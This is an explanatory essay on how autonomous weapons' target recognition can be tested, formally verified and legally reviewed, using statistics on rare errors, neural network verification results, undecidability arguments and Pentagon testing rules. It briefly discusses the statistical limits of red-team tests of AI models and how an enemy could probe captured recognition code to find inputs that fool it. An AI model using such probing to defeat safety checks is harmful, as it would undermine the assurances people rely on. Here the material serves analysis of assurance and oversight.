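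Experience since then fits this pattern. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports a comparison covering 7.1 million miles, in which cars run by the American company Waymo had 80 per cent fewer crashes with reported injuries per mile than a human benchmark. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026. That total was still short of 275 million, and Waymo had to put its cars on public roads to get that far.

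Kalra and Paddock could compare self-driving cars with human drivers because the United States counts road deaths and estimates the miles people drive, but nobody has equivalent figures for soldiers.

Tests of AI models have similar limits. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, studied tests in which people try to get a model to produce harmful answers. One well-known set of 520 prompts is large enough to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 100, which takes 299 harmless answers, but it barely distinguishes a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts from one that fails once in 2,000. The first would give 520 harmless answers about 59 per cent of the time, and the second about 77 per cent. Kaur concludes that current test sets are adequate for common harms and far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

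### The same weapon in two places

Even if testing established a weapon's error rates exactly, a commander could not tell from those rates alone how many of the people it selects will be civilians. Suppose it selects 95 per cent of fighters and misidentifies 1 per cent of civilians, and an army uses it in two places with 10,000 people each:

| | Town with 100 fighters | Front line with 9,000 fighters |
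|---|---|---|
| Fighters selected | 95 | 8,550 |
| Civilians selected | 99 | 10 |
| Civilians as a share of those selected | 51% | 0.1% |

The weapon works equally well in both places. In the town, however, it examines 9,900 civilians, and 1 per cent of them is 99 people, slightly more than the 95 fighters it selects. If a share *b* of the people are fighters, and the weapon selects a share *s* of fighters and a share *f* of civilians, then

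civilians as a share of those selected = *f*(1 − *b*) ÷ [*f*(1 − *b*) + *sb*].

An army that had used the weapon only at the front could truthfully report that 99.9 per cent of the people it selected were fighters. That figure would be a poor reason to send the weapon into the town, where it would select more civilians than fighters.

Suppose the army wants no more than 5 per cent of the people selected in the town to be civilians. If the weapon still selects 95 fighters, it can select only five of the 9,900 civilians, or about 1 in 2,000. Showing that it meets this limit would take about 6,000 trials with civilians, without a single error. Trials with fighters measure how often the weapon misses a lawful target, so a large test with few civilians can leave almost unknown the more important error rate, which is how often the weapon selects civilians.

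### Do the trials resemble the war?

The 3/*n* bound applies only to conditions like those of the test. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) explains that test cases for an AI system must include all the important inputs, in proportion to how often they will occur. The computer scientist Martyn Thomas made the same point about cars in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (2016), part of a mailing-list discussion of Kalra and Paddock's results. After another member worked out that a fleet of 100 cars could show an acceptable crash rate in a year, Thomas added that this holds only "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as for human drivers.

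For example, suppose a weapon mistakes every crutch for a rifle, and one civilian in 5,000 uses crutches. A test with 3,000 civilians has a 55 per cent chance of including nobody on crutches, so the weapon may well pass without a mistake. The bound would be correct for that population, since the weapon misidentifies only one civilian in 5,000 there. But if the army uses it near a hospital where one person in 20 is on crutches, it will misidentify 5 per cent of the people there.

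An overall figure can also hide a lack of evidence about particular conditions. If 2,990 of 3,000 error-free trials took place by day and ten at night, the night trials alone rule out only a night-time error rate above 26 per cent, and a commander planning a night attack needs that figure rather than the overall one.

A car company can record the streets where its cars will drive, but an army may not know which country it will fight in next. War also changes how civilians look and behave. They flee on foot with their belongings, wear helmets against shrapnel, and search ruined buildings for food. Testers can hire actors to do these things, but actors who know that nobody will shoot them may behave differently. Detectors became much less accurate when the drone's height or the camouflage changed, which suggests that these differences between testing and war could matter a great deal.

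### A thousand drones with the same fault

The bound also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose testers take 100 pictures of each of 30 civilians. A weapon that correctly classifies one of them in the first picture will probably do so in the other 99. In the worst case, the 3,000 pictures count as only 30 trials, and the upper bound is nearly 10 per cent.

A similar problem arises in use, when many weapons run the same software. Suppose an army has 1,000 drones, each of which examines one civilian a day, and the average error rate is 1 in 1,000. If the errors are independent, the drones will misidentify about one civilian a day. If instead the drones share a fault that makes them all err in an unusual kind of haze, which occurs on one day in 1,000, they will misidentify 1,000 civilians on that day and none on the other 999.

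The average is the same in both cases, but the second is much harder to detect. A year of testing has about a 69 per cent chance of including no such day. Testing all 1,000 drones for that year would not help, because they would all fly in the same weather. Showing that such days occur less than once in 1,000 would take about 3,000 days of testing without one, or more than eight years.

Designers could try to reduce such faults by requiring two separately developed recognition programs to agree before the weapon fires. If each program misidentified one civilian in 1,000 and their errors were independent, both would misidentify only one civilian in a million. An army could then apparently show that the combined error rate was very low by testing each program 3,000 times.

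Butler and Finelli reject this shortcut because it assumes that the programs fail independently, which testers cannot confirm without the testing they hoped to avoid. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who had 27 versions of a program written to the same specification and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini say one reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Two networks might both struggle with a man carrying a tripod in the rain. If they share half of their mistakes, they will both misidentify one civilian in 2,000 rather than one in a million. A second program can still help, but the army has to test the pair together to find out how much.

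### An enemy who looks for mistakes

A random test measures how often a weapon makes mistakes when nobody is trying to cause them, but an enemy can look for a rare situation in which the weapon fails and create that situation on purpose.

Suppose a recognition program misidentifies one picture in a million. If the enemy captures a drone and extracts the program, it can test the program on its own computers. By the same arithmetic as before, testing three million random pictures would give it a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that the program gets wrong. It can probably do better by adjusting pictures to push the program towards a mistake. Ukrainian officials say they have already recovered target-recognition code from Russian drones.

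Most enemies would use such a discovery to hide their own soldiers, which would make the weapon miss lawful targets. But an enemy who wanted to turn the population against the weapon's owners could give civilians coats with a pattern that the weapon mistakes for a uniform. The weapon's former error rate of one in a million would no longer apply to people wearing the coats.

An enemy could also leave a system alone until it has passed its tests and then interfere with it. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) shows that no finite test can rule this out. More trials would not solve the problem, though continued monitoring might.

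The army can employ people to act as the enemy during development. They will find weaknesses that random trials would miss, which engineers can then fix. If they find nothing, the army has learned that these people could not fool the weapon in the time they had. That is useful evidence, but it does not give an error rate, because nobody knows how hard the real enemy will try or what it will think of.

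### When the software changes

A test result applies to the version that the army tested. In principle, an update that corrects one mistake could introduce many others. Littlewood and Strigini write that the possible harm from a bad fix is "unbounded". They add that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be running the software for a long time without seeing a failure that the fix caused.

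This could make it difficult for an army to keep its evidence up to date during a war. Suppose testers can run 200 trials a day, so a test with 3,000 civilians takes 15 days. If the enemy changes its camouflage every week and engineers retrain the weapon each time, every version will be out of date before its test is finished. The army would have to choose between a version with too little testing and a tested version that no longer recognises the enemy.

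Evidence from earlier tests is still partly useful after a change if the change is small and engineers understand its effects. If they replace only the drone's steering software, and this doesn't affect recognition, they may not need to repeat the recognition test. But retraining a neural network can change millions of numbers at once, and engineers usually cannot tell from those numbers which pictures the network will now classify differently.

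Engineers can run the new version on the old test pictures, but if they used the weapon's mistakes on those pictures to improve it, a result with no errors may mean only that the new version has learned those particular cases. To get a new bound on its error rate, they need to test it on new pictures.

Fixing mistakes also brings diminishing returns, because the most common ones usually appear first. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures by the 40th failure, and 70 times by the 130th. They also cite data from some large systems where about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

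### Can an army manage with fewer trials?

Supporters of autonomous weapons can reply that simulations can add to the evidence from field trials. A computer can simulate millions of streets overnight, including combinations of weather, clothing and behaviour that would be expensive or dangerous to stage. By Butler and Finelli's figures, if a system receives one input a day and testers can check ten inputs a second, the wait for a failure falls from more than a million years to about 16 months. They set aside systems with so few inputs because the flight software they had in mind receives about ten every second. A weapon that decides whether to fire only once per mission might be closer to the system that receives one input a day.

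However, three million clean trials in a simulator put an upper limit on the error rate only in the simulator. If its designers forgot that people use crutches, none of those trials will include crutches. The army can compare the simulator with reality, but for rare mistakes that comparison also requires many real trials. Simulation is therefore better at finding mistakes than at showing that few remain. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) describes methods that work well when rare failures cluster in certain regions of the possible inputs, since testers can concentrate on those regions once they have found them.

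Testers can also learn more from each trial by making it harder. Suppose 90 per cent of bad weapons fail a test but only 10 per cent of good ones do. A good weapon is then nine times as likely to pass as a bad one. By Kaur's calculation, one pass provides as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts in an ordinary test for harms with a rate near 1 in 1,000. But the testers need to know how often good and bad weapons pass, which requires some other way of telling them apart.

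Prior knowledge can replace some trials too. One version of Littlewood and Strigini's model treats earlier evidence as additional failure-free running. If an army had good grounds to treat its knowledge of a weapon as equivalent to 2,000 failure-free trials, it would need only 1,000 more to reach the usual bound for a rate of 1 in 1,000. Justifying the 2,000 is difficult. Even if all five of a company's previous weapons met the requirement, the model gives the sixth only a 6 in 7 chance of meeting it if the army knows nothing else. That estimate also assumes that the sixth is the same kind of product, so it would not apply to a weapon that targets people if the previous five targeted radars.

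Narrow conditions of use make it easier for the test to resemble the use, and they can make a higher error rate tolerable. In the earlier example of civilian lorries, an error rate of one in ten was tolerable in the desert, and showing that the rate is below that takes 29 trials without an error. In the town, the rate had to be below one in 5,000, which takes about 15,000 such trials. Littlewood and Strigini similarly recommend designing the surroundings of computers in general so that the computers do not need extreme reliability. The army still has to make sure that the weapon stays in the desert and that the town's lorries do not enter the area where it is used.

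The last reply is staged deployment, in which an army uses the weapon on a small scale, monitors it, and expands its use if the results are good. Waymo got its evidence in roughly this way. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) examines how policy should weigh small short-term risks against larger long-term gains when early use helps the technology improve. A weapon can start with no risk of wrongly killing anyone if it only classifies people while soldiers make every decision.

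Once the weapon starts firing, monitoring is much harder than it is for cars. Police and insurers investigate car crashes, and the people involved can usually say what happened, but an army may have no access to the place it struck. It may also record a dead farmer as a fighter because the weapon selected him. Suppose the army discovers only one misidentification in four. If the weapon examines 3,000 civilians and the army hears of no mistakes, the upper bound on reported mistakes is 1 in 1,000, but the bound on all mistakes is about 4 in 1,000. The army may not know what share of mistakes it discovers.

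The people at risk also differ in how much choice they have. Waymo's passengers choose to ride in its cars, although pedestrians do not choose to share the road with those cars. Civilians in a war zone have no say in whether an army tries out its weapon among them.

### Nobody tests soldiers like this

If limited and unrealistic testing is a reason to reject autonomous weapons, it might seem to be a reason to reject human soldiers too. No army puts a recruit through 3,000 scored encounters with civilians before sending him on patrol. A recruit who spared 40 unarmed figures in a drill without a mistake would have shown only that his error rate in such drills was probably below about 7 per cent. In battle he will also be more tired and frightened, and the enemy will try to deceive him.

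A recruit needs less testing than a new neural network partly because armies already know a great deal about people. He has spent about 20 years recognising people, tools and moods in all kinds of light and weather. Nobody has to test whether he mistakes crutches for rifles, because he has seen crutches before and people with normal sight rarely make that mistake. In Littlewood and Strigini's terms, he clearly belongs to a population with a long record. A new neural network has no comparable population, and high scores on photographs don't show whether it will make a mistake that no person would make.

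This background knowledge gives good reason to expect that a soldier can recognise a crutch, but little reason to expect that he can tell a lookout from a shopkeeper with a phone. Trained people can make terrible mistakes, as they did in the *Vincennes* and Black Hawk cases.

Soldiers are also less likely than identical machines to make the same mistake. If one soldier mistakes a tripod for a rocket launcher, the man beside him may notice and shout. Soldiers can share an error if, for example, an officer wrongly tells a whole battalion that anyone in a white pickup truck is hostile. But some of them may doubt this when they see children in the back of a truck.

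In other respects, machines are easier to test. An army can freeze a program, run it on thousands of recorded encounters in an afternoon, and give every weapon the version it tested. Soldiers are harder to test because some are more careful than others, and a soldier may later be less alert than he was during the test.

An army could at least give soldiers and the machine the same test. If 100 soldiers each judged 30 recorded encounters with civilians, it would have 3,000 human decisions to compare with the machine's. Suppose much larger studies established that soldiers misidentify one civilian in 100. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, it would take about 5,400 trials to show that a machine with a 20 per cent lower error rate was better, and the machine would still have only about an even chance of passing. If soldiers misidentify only one civilian in 1,000, it would take about 54,000 trials.

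Soldiers would probably identify targets more accurately from recordings than in combat, because nobody is shooting at them while they watch. But they couldn't call out, walk closer or ask a neighbour, and soldiers may avoid many of their mistakes in these ways.

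## Could a mathematical proof replace testing?

Showing that an error is rare takes thousands of trials because each trial covers only one case, whereas a proof can cover infinitely many cases at once. For example, 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*) shows that any two even numbers add up to an even number, so nobody needs to test individual pairs.

Formal verification applies this idea to computer systems. Engineers write a model, which is a mathematical description of the system, and a specification, which states exactly what the system must do. They then prove, usually with software, that every possible run of the model meets the specification. If the system can violate the specification, the software may find a counterexample, which is an input that causes the violation.

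In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) discuss a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft that developers had tested in 1.5 million simulated encounters. They point out that these tests cannot rule out faults in a version that uses neural networks. Distances and speeds vary continuously, so there are always untested values between the tested ones.

A proof that a weapon never fires at a civilian would be far better than 3,000 trials without a mistake, but some researchers think there are mathematical limits to what such proofs can achieve.

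### A robot that has to judge a program

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) describes an engineer who delivers new software for a railway switch. A robot has reason to suspect that, on some input, the software might send a train onto a track where people are working. The robot must detain her if the software can do this and release her if it can't. She has given the robot the full source code, which is enough to determine the right answer, but no program can find that answer in every such case.

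The argument starts from the halting problem, which is to work out whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run for ever. No program can do this for every program and every input. If a program H could, someone could write a program C that takes the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would stop when given its own text. C runs for ever if H predicts that the program would stop, and stops if H predicts that it wouldn't. When C is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever H predicts, so H can't be right about every program.

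Englert and colleagues then show that anyone who could always judge switch software could also solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program B and any input *y*. The question is whether B ever stops when it runs on *y*.
2. Write switch software S that contains a copy of B and *y*. S receives a string of signals, and *n* is the length of the string.
3. S carries out the first *n* steps of B on *y*.
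4. If B stops within those *n* steps, S sends the train towards the workers. Otherwise, S sets the switch safely and finishes.
5. If B stops after 5,000 steps, any string of 5,000 or more signals causes an accident. If B never stops, no string does.
6. S is therefore dangerous exactly when B stops on *y*. A robot that could always tell whether switch software was dangerous could tell whether any program stops, which is impossible.

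S itself always finishes, in a time roughly proportional to *n*. So the robot's problem remains even if the engineer truthfully promises that her software will always finish.

In the military version, terrorists have tampered with some of the autopilots in driverless convoys, and drones land on the vehicles to check the code. The drones must use deadly force if the code is malicious, and only then. By the same argument, no drone can always make the right choice.

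The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a more general result in 1953. Rice's theorem is about properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no method can decide for every program whether it has the property. One example is the property of sometimes outputting "fire". For any program B and input *y*, someone can write a program that runs B on *y* and then outputs "fire". The new program outputs "fire" exactly when B stops on *y*, so a method that could always tell whether a program has this property would also solve the halting problem.

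### What undecidability leaves open

These results rule out one method that works for every program, but they don't prevent anyone from proving a particular program correct. Englert and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that features of a program's text can sometimes show that it will stop. For example, a program always stops if it carries out a list of simple instructions in order and never goes back to an earlier one. A designer who wants a checkable weapon can avoid the constructions that make programs hard to check.

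Englert and colleagues recommend formal verification. They would prefer that nobody developed lethal autonomous systems, but they propose requiring manufacturers to supply a specification, the software, and a proof that a computer can check. The engineer would have to prove her software safe, and the robot would only have to check her proof, which is much easier than finding one.

The harm from undecidability also depends on what the machine does when it has no answer. A drone could run a convoy's code on every possible input, starting with the shortest. It will eventually find an input that causes a crash if the code is malicious, but will search forever if the code is harmless. A drone that fired only after finding such an input would never attack a harmless convoy, though it might find a malicious one too late. But in the railway story, the robot detains the engineer while it searches,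 so an innocent engineer could stay locked up forever. The law of war requires attackers to treat people as civilians when in doubt, so a weapon that followed it would err in undecidable cases by failing to attack lawful targets rather than by attacking unlawful ones.

Undecidability usually doesn't apply to a program that recognises targets, because the program takes a picture of fixed size and always finishes. In principle, someone could run it on every possible picture. This is infeasible in practice, since there are 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible pictures of 100 by 100 pixels in 256 shades of grey, a number with more than 24,000 digits. The obstacle is therefore the amount of computing, which cleverer methods might reduce.

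The theorem also has little to do with ordinary target discrimination. The man in jeans with his rifle isn't a program, and a weapon that has to decide whether he is a fighter lacks information about him, whereas the robot in the railway story has full information. Englert and colleagues show that no machine can recognise the right choice in every situation that anyone could construct, which refutes some extravagant promises about ethical robots. They make no claim about whether a human guard could do better, and they accept that the hard cases may be rare and artificial.

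They also worry that a government might excuse a war crime by calling its robot's error "provably unavoidable". It would be a poor excuse, because the army could have refused any software without a proof.

### How large a network can anyone verify?

The networks that Katz and colleagues studied consist of simple units called ReLUs. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights and adds up the results. If the total is positive, the unit is "on" and outputs the total. Otherwise it is "off" and outputs zero. For a given pattern of on and off units, the whole network only multiplies and adds, so a computer can easily check a requirement for all the inputs that fit that pattern. But *n* units have up to 2ⁿ patterns, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

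Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether such a network can break a simple requirement is NP-complete. Two things are involved. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, because anyone can feed it through the network. Finding one, however, is as hard as a well-known logic puzzle called 3-SAT, which gives a list of conditions like "*a* or *b* or not *c*" and asks whether any choice of true and false satisfies them all. A network can represent each condition by computing

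1 − max(0, 1 − (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃)),

where each *q* is 1 if that part of the condition is true and 0 if it is false. The result is 1 if at least one part is true, and 0 otherwise. If the network adds up the results for all the conditions, the total equals the number of conditions only when every one of them holds. Asking whether the network can reach that total is therefore the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution. Every known method for such puzzles takes a time that grows explosively in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists.

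The worst case may be rare, though. Katz and colleagues built a tool that considers the two states of a unit separately only when it has to, which was often for only about a tenth of the units. They tried it on 45 collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each. They checked 42 of the networks in a defined set of situations where another aircraft is directly ahead, and proved that none of them ever reports "clear of conflict" in those situations. Proving a different requirement for 41 networks took more than four days of computing, and the tool ran out of time on the other four.

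Verification tools can now handle much larger networks. They compete every year on a shared set of problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven teams took part. The largest network in 2026 was a well-known image classifier with 138 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The winning tool proved all 18 requirements for that network.

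However, a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove things about it. The 2026 problems included two vision transformers, a newer type of image network, with only about 70,000 parameters each, and the winner proved 123 of the 200 requirements on them. Another tool reported proofs of all 200, but the organisers marked ten of its answers to other problems as wrong, and the transformer problems were badly suited to exposing false proofs. The competition's nearest equivalent to a weapon's recognition system was a simplified object detector for 52-by-52-pixel images, for which the winner proved 66 of the 72 requirements.

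Making a network easier to verify can also make it less accurate. One network in the 2026 competition, trained to be easier to verify, correctly classified 83.5 per cent of a standard set of small pictures. For 66 per cent of the set, a tool could prove that the answer was right and would stay right if the picture changed very slightly. For changes four times as large, the developers used a version with different training. It classified only 57.2 per cent correctly, and the tool could prove that the answer was right and would stay right for 35.5 per cent.

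The tools themselves make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues list 94 answers by the fourth-placed tool, and one by the winner, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds numbers, so a proof may fail for the real program in borderline cases. One remedy is to make each tool produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check, and the organisers hope to require this eventually.

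### A requirement that nobody can write down

Most of the requirements on image networks in the competition concern robustness, which means that small changes to a picture leave the network's answer the same. For a picture *x* and a small number *ε*, the requirement is roughly:

if every pixel of *x′* differs from the same pixel of *x* by at most *ε*, then label(*x′*) = label(*x*).

For the vision transformers, *ε* was 1/255, or one step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. Such a proof is useful against an enemy who makes tiny changes to fool the network, but it covers only pictures almost identical to *x*. If the man in jeans turns his head, many pixels change by far more than one step.

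Researchers have tried to describe more realistic changes to images. One set of problems covers movements of an indoor camera, but its examples are shifts of about a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of less than a thousandth of a degree. Another set uses a second network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits. A proof then covers every version that the second network can generate within a certain range, but it doesn't show that those versions match what a real camera would record.

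Robustness also doesn't make an answer right. Suppose a network labels a man with a folded umbrella "combatant". Engineers might prove that it gives the same label to every picture within 1/255 of that one. The proof would be correct, and it would guarantee that the network makes the same mistake on all of them.

An army would like to prove that the network never labels a civilian "combatant". The specification would have to define, in terms of pixels, exactly which pictures show civilians, and nobody can write that definition. The law defines civilians by what they are not, and a person's status may depend on facts that no picture shows. Even for something as visible as an ambulance, no known formula picks out all the pictures that contain one. If engineers had such a formula, they could use it to recognise ambulances and might not need the network. They could instead use a second network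 to identify the pictures that show ambulances, but a proof would then show only that the two networks agree.

The collision-avoidance networks don't have this problem because their inputs are distances, angles and speeds. "The other aircraft is close and directly ahead" is easy to state as limits on those numbers. Even so, Katz and colleagues found that 35 of the 36 networks they checked failed one of their requirements, that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst option when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The developers later decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable and the requirement was too strict. Since experts can get a requirement wrong with only five numerical inputs, they will find it much harder to write correct ones for a street full of people.

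### Proving what a weapon does with a label

Engineers can avoid part of the problem by separating recognition from the decision to fire. A network labels objects in the camera image, and a small program applies written rules to those labels to decide whether to fire. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends this kind of design, in which a component that reasons with explicit statements makes the main decisions, so that engineers can verify them. Arkin's ethical governor has a similar structure.

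Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues verified a program of this kind, called Ethan, in 2016. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that Ethan is for exceptional situations, where a separate planning system suggests several plans, each labelled with any ethical principles it would violate. Ethan ranks the plans by a policy that people have written for that kind of situation, and chooses the best. The researchers used model checking, in which software examines every state a program could reach. They proved that Ethan chooses a plan that violates a principle only if all the other plans are worse. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) reports that Ethan was applied to an autonomous aircraft.

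The proof covers Ethan's choice between the plans, but not the notes attached to them. Suppose one plan is to land on a road, with the note "may injure a driver", and another is to land in a field, with no note. Ethan will choose the field, and it will have followed its policy perfectly even if the planning system failed to notice children playing there.

The same limit applies to what researchers call beliefs, the statements that such programs reason about. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes a model checker that examines the code a robot will run, so there is no risk that the model differs from the program. It can check that the robot will eventually believe it has reached its destination, but a robot that is lost could also meet that requirement.

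Constraints like Arkin's can guarantee only that a robot obeys the rules somebody has written, and only if the facts supplied to those rules are true. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* therefore goes too far when it describes such constraints as a way to guarantee that robots "will always obey the Laws Of War".

Some facts, such as a target's location, are much easier to guarantee than others. Suppose an army wants a weapon never to attack outside a certain valley, and has good grounds to think that the weapon's estimate of a target's position is never wrong by more than 50 metres. If the program permits an attack only when the estimated position is at least 50 metres inside the boundary, engineers can prove that the target is in the valley. They can prove that the weapon obeys a time limit in the same way, by allowing for the largest possible error in its clock. An enemy who interferes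 with satellite navigation could make the 50-metre figure false, so the army would have to test it separately.

No similar margin exists for a label. If a network labels an object a tank with a confidence of 0.94, that number doesn't limit how wrong the label can be, because it is just another output of the same network.

For example, suppose a weapon may fire only if four conditions hold:

- The target is inside the valley.
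- The time is between 6 and 8 in the morning.
- The label is "tank".
- The confidence is at least 0.9.

Each condition is either true or false, which gives 16 combinations, and a model checker can confirm that the program permits an attack in only one of them. At ten past seven, a farmer drives a combine harvester into the valley. The network labels it "tank" with a confidence of 0.94, and the weapon fires, killing the farmer. The program has done exactly what the engineers proved it would do.

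The proof is still valuable because it limits how often the network's mistakes can matter. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) proposes exploring how formal verification and experiments on physical robots can complement each other, as they do here. Suppose the commander knows that the valley contains at most 20 civilian vehicles, and 3,000 trials without a mistake support an error rate below 1 in 1,000. The weapon would then misidentify fewer than 0.02 vehicles on average. If it could stray into a nearby town with 1,000 civilian vehicles, the average could be as high as one. A proof can rule out attacks in the town if the position estimates are good enough, but the error rate has to come from the trials.

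## How are autonomous weapons checked before and during use?

Proofs can show that a weapon will stay inside a valley, and trials can estimate an upper limit on its errors there. The government that wants the weapon decides whether this evidence is good enough to send it to war, and no international body has that job. The people who later plan an attack with the weapon have a separate duty to check the target.

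### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires any state party that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers in the defence ministry or armed forces usually do this, with advice from engineers and doctors. The treaty does not require states to publish the result or show it to anyone. The United States has not joined the treaty, but it has reviewed its weapons since 1974.

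Reviewers ask whether any treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct it at a military target or limit its effects. They judge the weapon by its normal, expected use. A rifle passes easily because the soldier using it is responsible for telling lawful targets from unlawful ones.

An autonomous weapon does part of the job of telling lawful targets from unlawful ones, so its reviewers also need to know how well it does this against different targets and in different places. They might approve a weapon for use against radars in a desert but reject it for use against lorries in a town. Mexico's delegate said at this year's talks in Geneva that legal reviews were needed to identify such conditions in advance, according to a United Nations transcript.

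The lawyers depend on the engineers for evidence. If a test report gives an accuracy of 99 per cent, the lawyers have to ask whether the other 1 per cent were tanks the system missed or buses it mistook for tanks. They may have little time to ask, because legal reviews take place during procurement and states are changing their procurement procedures to adopt AI faster, according to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute briefing described by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

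A new collection of examples may help reviewers who have little experience with these weapons. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2026), describes it as a field manual of realistic situations in the air, on land and at sea, each with questions about the law. States can use it to test their policies and compare how they interpret the law. But it tests only people's legal reasoning, so reviewers still have to find out what the weapon's camera can recognise.

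### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

A review covers only the version of the weapon that the reviewers examined. A state should review the weapon again after a significant modification, but nobody has settled how much the software must change before the weapon counts as new. Fixing the battery display clearly doesn't make it a new weapon, but retraining the recognition network might, because that can change what the weapon fires at. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports concerns that AI systems receive updates continuously. If updates arrive faster than lawyers can review them, each version will be out of date before its review is finished, much as with testing.

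American regulators face a similar problem with medical software. They let a manufacturer get advance approval for a defined set of changes and the tests each must pass. Military lawyers could do the same for changes such as retraining a weapon on new camouflage patterns. This works only for changes that can be described beforehand, and an enemy will try to make other changes necessary.

A weapon that learns while in use is even harder to review, because the version that fires may not have existed at the time of the review. The ICRC thinks such a weapon may be indiscriminate by nature if its user cannot understand, predict or explain what it does. It wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. Freezing the program before deployment lets reviewers examine the version that will fire, but the weapon then cannot adapt until somebody updates it.

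### How the Pentagon tests autonomous weapons

The United States has published some of the most detailed rules of any government. Its Directive 3000.09 requires developers to check a weapon's hardware and software rigorously and test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request further instructions. Developers must also make failures less likely and limit their consequences.

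After the main operational test, any change to the weapon requires more testing. Engineers first rerun earlier tests to check that the change has not damaged the safety features. If the weapon can now behave in a new way, they have to test that behaviour too.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials twice, once before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. Human-supervised weapons, such as the Phalanx gun, don't need this approval if they defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks. The deputy defence secretary can waive the requirement for other weapons when the military need is urgent.

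The directive does not set a maximum error rate, so two officials could see the same result, such as one misidentification in 2,000 trials, and disagree about whether the weapon is ready. A single figure for all weapons would make little sense, but without any figure, outsiders cannot tell how strict the approval is. Sari's paper from this year still cites the 2023 version of the directive.

A Pentagon manual from December 2024 adds guidance on operational tests of autonomous systems and systems that use AI. In 2023, a committee of the US National Academies found that the Air Force lacked a standard, repeatable process for testing AI. The committee recommended appointing a senior official to champion such testing, and moving from separate tests at fixed stages to continuous testing. It assessed only the Air Force, and practice may have improved since.

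However, fewer people can now check weapons tests independently. Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in the 1980s to have test results judged by people outside the programmes that develop the weapons. In May 2025, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46, which he said would save more than $300 million a year. Testing continued, because the Army, Navy and Air Force run most trials through their own test organisations, but the office has fewer people to notice when a test omits a relevant case, such as civilians on crutches.

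### Certification instead of control

Mary Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who studies robotics at George Mason University, would give testing a much larger role. In a 2019 article, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, she argued that "meaningful human control" was the wrong demand, because people under pressure react slowly and misjudge what they see. She proposed meaningful human certification, in which rigorous tests would have to show that a weapon identifies targets better than people do.

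Certification tests have an advantage over a rule that somebody must approve each shot, because they can reveal how often the weapon is wrong. An operator with two seconds to press a button satisfies the approval rule without checking anything. But certifiers would need soldiers' error rate, which is unknown, and thousands of trials for each kind of place where an army might use the weapon.

DARPA's ASIMOV programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), which began in 2024, is trying to measure some of what a certifier would need to know. Its contractors generate military scenarios and develop ways to measure how ethically difficult each one is and how ready a given autonomous system is to handle it. The programme doesn't build weapons.

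If this works, a commander might learn that a weapon is ready to be used against a convoy on an empty road but not against the same convoy near a market, which would be more useful than one overall score. But somebody has to decide what makes a scenario difficult, and, as with any simulation, a weapon that succeeds in generated scenarios may still fail on a real street.

Even a perfect certificate covers only a type of weapon, so the conditions of each use still need to be checked. Similarly, aviation authorities certify a type of aircraft, but pilots still check the weather before they take off.

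### Checking the particular target

In 1999, American planners targeted a Yugoslav arms agency in Belgrade that may well have been a military objective, but they mistook another building for its headquarters. The bombs struck where the planners had aimed them and destroyed the Chinese embassy, killing three people.

Sari divides target verification into four elements. One is deciding the target's legal category. Another, which he calls individuation, is confirming that the person or object about to be struck is the one the information describes.

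He argues that the duty covers all four, because the treaty requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked" and not a type of target. He also cites the war crimes case against Dragomir Milošević, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. The defence argued that attacks were lawful because of the character of the zones where they took place, but the appeal judges required an examination of who was targeted in each incident.

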